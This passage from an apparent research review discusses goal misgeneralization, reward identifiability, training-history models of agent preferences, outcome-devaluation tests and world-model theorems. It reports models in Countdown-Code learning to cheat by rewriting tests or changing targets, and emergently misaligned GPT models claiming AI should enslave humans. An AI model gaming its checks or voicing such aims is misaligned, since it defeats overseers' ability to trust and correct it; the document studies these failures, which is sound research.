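| Reward B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Under both A and B, choosing right earns 0.75 on average and choosing left earns 0.25, so the mouse's behaviour can't distinguish them. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, it should choose left under A, where left earns 0.75 and right earns 0.25, but right under B, where right earns 2.25 and left earns 0.75.

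Reward B is bizarre, and it is possible only because we allowed the reward to depend on both the mouse's choice and where it lands. If the reward could depend only on where the mouse lands, A would be the only reward consistent with the two averages. Skalse and colleagues note that their result depends on this sort of freedom. Most people would reject B without an experiment, but they'd be relying on their sense of which rewards are plausible, which they can't get from the mouse's behaviour.

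### Why knowing the training reward is not enough

AI developers know the training reward because they wrote it or trained a model to produce it, whereas an ecologist has to compare currencies such as a bee's rate and efficiency to guess what selection favoured. But knowing the reward may not tell developers what their agent is after, even when the reward specifies the right behaviour. In the coin game, for example, the reward function gives 10 points for touching the coin wherever it is, so it already specifies the right behaviour for levels with a moved coin.

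But the learning algorithm uses only the values that the reward function gives in the levels the agent plays. Suppose the programmers had instead written a function that gives 10 points for reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin always stands. With the same random seed, every reward, update and final weight would have been the same, so knowing which function the programmers wrote can't help predict how the policy will behave when the coin moves.

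The last row of Skalse and colleagues' table generalizes this point. Someone who knows the exact reward for every path the agent could take in training still knows nothing about rewards in situations that training couldn't reach. The training reward does rule out many objectives, such as "stay on the left", which would have earned nothing. Other objectives still fit, and the inductive biases of the network and its learning algorithm affect which of them the agent acts on.

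### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

The coin problem is about goals, but an observer who knows an agent's goal can still fail to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that makes the best decision according to its own model of the world. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, and ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

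Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called old and new. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients did well on the new treatment and half did well on the old one. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it choose?

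The training data show what happens to the 40 per cent who were at that level anyway. They don't show what would happen to the other 60 per cent if a drug moved them there, so the AI's model could contain anything about them. It might imply a success rate for the new treatment of anywhere from 40 per cent (if none of the others benefit) to 100 per cent (if all do). For the old treatment, the range is 20 to 80 per cent. The new treatment's advantage in the AI's model therefore lies between

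$$0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$$

Since this range includes positive and negative values, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues build two models that agree on all the training data but lead to opposite treatments. The observer could make a firm prediction if the new situation had been common enough in training. With the same success rates, the bottom of the range is above zero if more than two thirds of the training patients have the relevant blood pressure.

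Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, but not knowing what it is trying to achieve widens it. Suppose the agent has learned its own idea of health, and we know only that it agrees with the intended measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates health. The bottom of the range then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the agent's idea relates to the intended measure, the bottom falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observations are useless. The same happens if the agent learns that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but not how.

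These limits apply to guarantees, because the calculation allows every model that fits the data, however strange. Training may be far more likely to produce some of those models than others, and an observer who knew which ones could often make a good guess without a guarantee. The results also assume that the agent chooses the best action by its own model, which real agents do only approximately.

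### How much more varied training helps

Varying the training can reduce the number of objectives that fit it. The coin experiments support this, as does a game that Shah and colleagues describe, in which agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step rounds, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step rounds encountered situations without monsters and learned to go for the apples.

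However, each variation in the training environment rules out only the objectives it separates from the intended one, and someone has to think of the variation first. The coin agent's 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except where the coin was. The yellow line in the maze appeared in random places, which prevented the agent from using location as a proxy, but moving the line could not separate its color from its shape.

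Training can also include the right kind of variation but too little of it. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Even training levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal may not prevent a policy from learning the proxy if those levels are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels separate the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it may stop at this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this and add that if a fraction $\beta$ of levels separate the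 goals after training, and the policy can lose more than $C$ on each of them, its average loss can exceed $\beta C$.

They then measured how many such levels ordinary training needs. In mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents went to the wrong place until about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In mazes where it was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. A version of the game with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent. All these figures come from small grid worlds, and the differences between them suggest that no single percentage works for every environment.

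Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels on which the agent has high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score. A mouse that goes to an empty corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will make those levels common in training. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst regret over all levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any mixture of those levels. In the corner maze, every version of the method they tried worked when 1 per cent of the underlying levels separated the goals. The best version, which was given the highest achievable score for each level, worked in all three games with as few as one such level in 100,000. But in the game with keys and chests, a version that estimated that score from the agent's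 best results did worse than ordinary training, because the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance.

An experimenter can also vary the environment after training to find out which objective the agent has learned. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that such experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent is an optimal utility maximiser that generalises perfectly and the observer can see everything relevant. They doubt that language models meet these conditions. In one of their tests, a language model had to cross a grid that contained a useless key. It almost always reached the exit, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model might have a slight objective of collecting keys, or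 the key might just have confused it.

The regret method needs a program that can generate levels that distinguish the goals, and a reward that is correct on those levels. The coin game meets both conditions because the coin is easy to move and the agent still gets a reward for touching it. To distinguish "give the right answer" from "give the answer the user wants", a developer needs questions on which the user is mistaken and the rater knows it. If the rater shares the user's mistake, the agreeable answer gets a higher reward, and adding more such questions would strengthen the wrong objective.

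## Predicting new preferences from the training history

To predict which objective an agent will act on when several fit its training, a theory must account for inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that earn the same reward. It may also need to account for the order of training, because the preferences an agent already has can affect what it learns next.

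Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make forecasts from both. Given a list of the goals an agent trained on, they predict which of two objects it will choose when it has never had to choose between them before.

### Three hundred agents and their choices

The agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares, which they saw as small colour images. Each training maze contained a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 objects.

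Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. That gave 108 agents. Another 190 agents brought the total to 298. Some of the mazes used to train those 190 also contained a worthless distractor object.

Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. Agents trained without distractors had never received a reward that depended on choosing between two objects, so they could have chosen erratically.

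Suppose each object has a score $V$, and the agent picks A over B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)})$. This assumption is demanding because the odds must multiply. An agent that picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, must pick A over C nine times in ten ($3 \times 3 = 9$ to 1). Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the higher-scoring object was the one the agent chose more often.

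That figure shows only that each agent's choices were consistent with one another, because the scores came from that agent's other choices. We see the connection to training when we compare agents with different histories.

Shape usually outweighed colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, though one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks, the kind used here, tend to classify by shape. But in the maze of Langosco and colleagues, the agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, so whether shape outweighs colour depends on the particular shapes and colours.

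Early preferences also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage of training interfered with the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone, and its preference for red grew stronger. A plausible reason is that the agent was already heading for red things, so it reached the red cross often enough from the start. Its rewards would then have varied little between rounds, leaving training little to strengthen. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

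### Simulating the growth of a preference

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the simplest version, feature $i$ has an adjustable number $w_i$ and a fixed salience $s_i$, and the agent values the feature at $s_i w_i$. An object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The chance that the agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, is $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. The simulation then adjusts the numbers by gradient ascent on

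$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The first term stands for the training reward. The second term, weighted by $\tau$, favours some indecision and stops $v$ from growing for ever. Since $(1-p)/p = e^{-v}$, the slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 - \tau v$. For each feature of the goal object, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i} = (1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,s_i$$

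Features that the goal lacks don't change. The climb ends when $v$ reaches $1/\tau$, the target value. Until then, the goal's two numbers grow in proportion to their saliences, so if the object starts at value $v_0$, feature $i$ gains

$$\frac{s_i^2}{s_{\text{colour}}^2 + s_{\text{shape}}^2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_0\right)$$

The salience appears squared because it affects both how fast the number grows and how much the number counts.

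Suppose shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, all values start at zero, and the target is 2. After training on a red cross, the cross shape gets $4/5$ of the target value and red gets $1/5$, so a black cross is worth 1.6 and a red ring 0.4. If the agent is offered both, it should reach the black cross in 67 per cent of episodes, the red ring in 20 per cent and neither in 13 per cent.

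Many other values would have worked equally well in training. An agent that valued red at 2 and crosses at 0 would reach red crosses just as often. The saliences determine which of these solutions the agent learns, so inductive bias enters the model through them.

Now train the same agent on a red ring. That object is already worth 0.4, so it needs only 1.6 more, of which the ring shape gets 1.28 and red gets 0.32. These are the values after this and several other histories:

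| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.40 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.72 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.60 |
| Blue cross, then red ring | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Red ring, then blue cross | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

The agent in the third row finished its training on rings, but the model predicts that it will choose a black cross over a black ring slightly more often than not. Training on the red ring has raised the value of red, and the ring shape has a lower value than it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the stages swaps the values of cross and ring. In the last two rows, the goals share no features and the order makes no difference. In the real agents, too, Brown and Young found strong order effects only between goals that shared a feature.

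The full model replaces the separate saliences with a matrix, so training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. In the fitted matrix, training on crosses makes rings less attractive. The matrix also yields a strength for each feature, comparable to $s_i^2$ above. Cross is strongest at 8.9, followed by ring and plus at 6.1, blue at 4.8, red at 4.5, diamond at 3.5 and black at 1.6. Red is stronger than diamond, which fits the agent that preferred red things after being trained on a red diamond.

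### How much the history predicts

Brown and Young estimated these strengths by fitting 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, to the choices they had observed. They didn't derive the strengths from the design of the network, so the method can forecast the result of a new training history only after someone has seen how similar agents turned out.

To test it, they hid a quarter of the histories, fitted the numbers to the rest and predicted the hidden agents' choices. In a harder test, they fitted the numbers to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. The losses below measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and zero means a perfect match. The last column shows how often each model, fitted to all the data, picked the more popular object.

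| Model | Loss on hidden histories | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Popular object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind (treats the stages as simultaneous) | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Memoryless (uses only the last stage) | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The memoryless model does much worse, so an observer who knows only an agent's most recent goal lacks a lot of useful information. But knowing which goal came first barely improves the predictions, except in the harder test. This may be partly because few histories could show an order effect. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture the order effects.

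The method's accuracy of 87.7 per cent may not be comparable with the 89.7 per cent from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. It fell to 79 per cent when the researchers left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The 79 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare, because the fitted scores also concerned only the choice between two objects.

All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, trained in one kind of maze, and went through at most two stages of training. Each training history was run with only one random seed. Brown and Young reply that the many similar histories substitute for repeated runs, which is reasonable for the averages. But chance could still have shaped the agent in an individual case, such as the blue diamond followed by the red cross. An earlier study of the yellow-line maze, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization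 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained at least 100 agents in every version of its simplified maze.

The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects built from a colour and a shape, but it might fail for a goal such as "the right answer", which has no obvious list of features.

### Does the agent contain these values?

Brown and Young worked out the ten numbers entirely from behaviour and training histories, without examining the networks' internals. Any agent whose choices are consistent enough will have scores that describe them, whether it represents outcomes or just turns towards cross-like patches of pixels. The numbers therefore may not be the agent's goals, although Brown and Young write of what agents "learn to value".

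The scores are therefore as-if objectives, but they are better than a single label such as "wants red crosses" because they predict choices in hundreds of new situations. They support the modest thesis, but only tests on the network's internals could show whether the network contains anything that corresponds to them.

Even as a summary of behaviour, a fixed score for each object can hide how an agent's preferences vary with its surroundings. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and, in others, to the corner where cheese had been placed during training. Three features of the maze predicted its destination with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. Averaging over many mazes would make the agent appear to have a moderate preference for cheese, when its preference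 depended on the layout.

### One reward, two histories

Language models go through more training stages than the maze agents, and researchers seldom know exactly what each stage taught them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a case where they could check this. A model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the problem, and another holds the test that checks the answer. The model is rewarded if the test passes, so it can earn the reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass.

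Of eight models trained on this task by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of those examples were cheats, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated. But after the same reinforcement learning as before, two of them cheated more than 96 per cent of the time.

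The reward was the same in both cases, but the models now had a small probability of cheating, which reinforcement could increase. To check that the examples of cheating were responsible, rather than fine-tuning in general, the researchers kept the total number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. Smaller models began cheating sooner when the share was 10 or 20 per cent than when it was 5 per cent.

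Training history isn't enough to predict a model's preferences either. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with the same examples and rewards as the other models but still hardly ever cheated, possibly because of its earlier training. The rewards alone can't explain this difference.

### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger result, about behaviour that the training did not cover. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, and every answer was code with a security flaw that it did not mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

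The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm. On a chosen set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 per cent with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

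Control models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did those trained to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and this didn't produce similar misalignment.

Fine-tuning on examples penalizes prediction errors instead of giving rewards, but the same point about selection applies. Training strengthened the same answers in both versions of the training data, yet the resulting models behaved differently on questions that neither version contained. A theory that considers only which actions training strengthened would predict no difference between the models.

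To see what it leaves out, think of the model as a mixture of characters, like Alice and Bob in the experiment of Barzdukas and colleagues. Suppose a malicious character has a weight of 1 per cent and a helpful one has 99 per cent. When nobody asks for a flaw, the malicious character writes insecure code half the time and the helpful one does so once in a hundred. If training reweighted the characters by Bayes' rule, a single insecure answer would raise the malicious character's weight to

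$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

If the user has asked for a flaw, both characters supply it equally often, and the weight stays at 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, and gradient training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. But the sketch shows how a request can change what training strengthens even when the answer stays the same. Betley and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect of training depends on the intent the assistant seems to have.

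Pretraining is the obvious candidate for the source of such characters, since the text of the Internet contains plenty of villains. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had been through pretraining only, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A forecast needs this sort of information in addition to the training data. So far, though, predictions have mostly come after the effects were discovered. Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field.

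### Giving permission for the shortcut

If the apparent intent matters, developers should be able to change what a model learns by changing only the description of the task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code example and removing it before the tests. Emergent misalignment almost disappeared, though the model still wrote insecure code. The same line worked on two other datasets.

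A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked. A similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors had no such effect, so the improvement didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

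Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the idea to a shortcut that a flawed reward might favour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test and would fail on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for hard-coded answers, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same programs without that request. Unrelated instructions were much less effective.

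The explanation predicts that adding an instruction to training should reduce later misbehaviour more if the instruction already makes the original model misbehave. In four of five cases, the correlation between these two effects was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, which used Qwen 2 itself, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet adding them to training still reduced cheating afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think this model was bad at following instructions before the fine-tuning. Even so, the result fits poorly with the explanation, which requires the instruction to make cheating likely first.

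Both papers used fine-tuning on fixed examples. Reinforcement learning could differ, because the model produces its own answers and the instruction also changes which ones it tries. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used the technique in reinforcement learning for production models. They approximated that setting by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written under the instruction. When they repeated the training instruction in the tests, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent for a version trained on another model's answers.

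So the tendency remained, and Dubiński and colleagues found the same with insecure code requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent when the question came inside a note about preparing a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. Describing the act as acceptable had apparently limited where the bad behaviour appeared.

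The order of the training data also matters. When the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template, 22 per cent of answers were misaligned, even when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. When they trained on the insecure code first and 10,000 helpful answers afterwards, the same prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.4 per cent of the time. The amounts of data differed, so the comparison is rough, but training on helpful answers afterwards seems to have removed far more of the tendency than mixing them in did.

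Predicting a language model's new preferences would require something like Brown and Young's matrix, which records how much training on one thing carries over to another. Similarity of wording is a poor substitute. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that suppressed behaviour returned more strongly when a new prompt put the model into an internal state close to its state during training. The similarity between these internal states predicted the return better than any comparison of the texts did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one model family, Qwen2.5.

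## When the policy represents its goal

Two rats can go through the same training and press a lever equally often for the same food, but for different reasons. One may press to get the food, while the other may press because it sees the lever and pressing has always been rewarded. The history of rewards explains why both rats press, but we can't predict from it which of them will stop if the food becomes worthless. We also need to know whether the rat represents the food, so an explanation that mentions only what training rewarded is incomplete.

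### The outcome-devaluation test

Psychologists separate the two cases with a test called outcome devaluation (Adams and Dickinson, 1981, cited in *Predictive representations*, 2024). First, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food undesirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

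In a simple model of habit, the tendency to press depends on a stored number, $Q(\text{press})$, which past rewards have built up. A goal-directed rat instead combines what it expects from pressing with how much it wants that now:

$$V(\text{press}) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{press})\,v(o)$$

Here $o$ is an outcome, such as food, and $v(o)$ is its present value to the rat. Nausea lowers $v(\text{food})$, so $V(\text{press})$ falls before the rat presses again. $Q(\text{press})$ can't fall until the rat presses and gets the devalued food, which is why the experimenter withholds food during the test.

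In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats showed the habitual pattern. Those that had learned to avoid sucrose pellets pressed as often as other rats while no pellets came, and less often once pressing produced pellets again. A rat could also keep pressing because it still likes the food, so experimenters check whether it does. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing for a devalued food but went to the food tray less, so the food had lost its appeal. Rats in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* showed the goal-directed pattern. Given two levers just after eating their fill of one reward, they pressed less on the lever that used to produce it.

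The amount of training seems to matter. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a devalued drink, whereas *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that extensively trained animals often keep responding after devaluation. The effect is less reliable in people. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) cite five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people by overtraining them.

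Passing the test is good evidence that an animal represents the outcome, but it doesn't require a full model of the world. An animal could store how often each situation $s'$ tends to follow from its present one, $s$, and multiply these numbers by the current rewards:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

This stored summary, $M$, is called the successor representation. If food loses its value, $R$ changes and the animal stops pressing the lever at once. But if the experimenter rewires the levers, $M$ is out of date and the animal needs new experience to correct it. *Predictive representations* notes that the early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, so either kind of knowledge could explain their results.

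Failing the test is harder to interpret. Researchers often model habits as model-free reinforcement learning, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes recent accounts that attribute habits to repetition alone. A trained network that fails might therefore have little in common with a rat that fails.

### Devaluing an outcome for an artificial agent

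When the policy is frozen, the test works only if the agent has some way to find out that the outcome has lost its value. If a programmer sets the coin's reward to zero after training, the coin agent will behave as before, even if it represents the coin and steers towards it, because its policy never receives the reward.

One test would be to place the agent next to coins and train it briefly with a penalty for touching them. The experimenter would then freeze its weights again, put it at the start of a long level with the coin out of sight, and see whether it still runs to the right. If it stayed put, that would suggest it had connected running to the right with the coin. The experiment would need a control, because the extra training might just have made the agent reluctant to move.

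Schulz and Scheuber propose a similar experiment on language-model agents. One copy of an agent trains briefly to earn rewards by responding to cues, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. An agent that keeps responding may have a weak record of which response earns which outcome, or its link from cue to response may be too strong. Silencing that link should restore sensitivity to the devaluation only if the link was too strong. They add that this works only if the agent's habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart.

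The closest experiment on current models changes the instruction instead of the reward. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, fine-tuned seven models on recorded solutions to household, science and shopping tasks. They then replaced only the task in the prompt with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For example, the recorded action might be to select a blue product when the new task requires a red one. In most settings, the models chose the recorded action more often as fine-tuning continued.

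This resembles the way a rat's behavior becomes habitual with practice, though Liu and colleagues don't make the comparison. They attribute the model's behavior to selection pressure. A model can predict a recorded action by checking the task or by continuing the obvious sequence of steps, and training rewards both equally. In one case, a model correctly restated its task as putting two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

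They also replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask what they should do. In the household simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81 per cent of its responses. The rate was 99.7 per cent when the situation suggested an obvious next step and 29 per cent when the model had a choice to make. An agent that acts without knowing its task can't be using that task to choose its action, at least on that step. But this doesn't show that the same model ignores a task when it has one.

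*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to changing the value of an outcome. Seven language models wrote essays, translations and other texts, each in two versions. The prompts differed only in what would happen if the text succeeded, such as which country's people would be saved. Judges who couldn't see these consequences compared the versions to find out whether a model wrote better when it preferred the outcome. As the title indicates, preferring an outcome doesn't always make a model work better for it. The preference might still influence a choice between two outcomes, which is closer to what the rats faced.

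An agent can also pass a related test because its designers built in the ability. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes simulated agents that learned from reward to leave by the left or right exit at random. When given a goal that wasn't part of this training, the agents reached it in at least 97 per cent of trials, because their design included a separate way to choose actions by predicting the results.

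### When an agent must have a model of the world

A policy that steers towards outcomes needs some knowledge of what its actions lead to. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that give conditions under which a capable agent must have learned this.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which affects its score but not its environment. They assume that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and that the agent is told of any change to it. The agent must do well after every change in a large set, which includes changes to each variable in the environment and random mixtures of such changes.

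The theorem shows that, for almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always decides optimally. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a medical AI gains 1 point for flagging a patient who has a disease, loses 1 for flagging a patient who doesn't, and gets 0 for not flagging. We want to know the probability $p$ of disease among patients who have received a new drug. We tell the AI that a patient comes from this group with probability $q$, and otherwise from a group that is entirely free of the disease. Flagging then earns on average

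$$q\,(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

An optimal AI starts flagging when $q$ exceeds $1/(2p)$, so if it starts at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. If $p$ is below one half, we mix in patients who all have the disease instead. The full proof uses many such mixtures to recover the probabilities and which variables cause which.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps and receive different goals. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The effects of actions may be random, but their probabilities stay fixed. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability.

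The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an action that succeeds 75 per cent of the time, like a step on the icy floor described earlier, the largest possible errors are:

| Longest sequence of subgoals | As good as the best agent ($\delta = 0$) | Half as likely to succeed ($\delta = 0.5$) | A tenth as likely ($\delta = 0.9$) |
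|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An agent that succeeds at very long tasks at least a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned a good deal about its world, even if it usually fails.

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to try the icy step 100 times and succeed either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, signalling its choice by its first action. A capable agent picks the alternative it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches about 75, the step must succeed about 75 per cent of the time.

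Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

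Many agents fall outside these theorems. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about transition probabilities. The coin agent doesn't accept different goals, and it performs badly when the coin moves, so neither theorem applies to it. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover the foraging agents either, because each had a single task, though they may have learned some model of their patches.

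Even for an agent that qualifies, a world model is different from an objective, because someone could use the same map to find a coin or to avoid it. In the 2025 theorem, the user supplies the goal as an input, so the proof can't reveal any further goal of the agent's own. The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy it, since anyone could work out the transition probabilities by looking up enough entries, but an agent using the table would act without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept that their result shows a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

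### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses such knowledge. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no separate world model, but its network had a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It updated this memory three times before every move.

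The researchers guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained linear probes to read these answers from the agent's memory. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for the square and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves.

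The decoded arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced an attractive but impossible route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans predicted its later moves more accurately.

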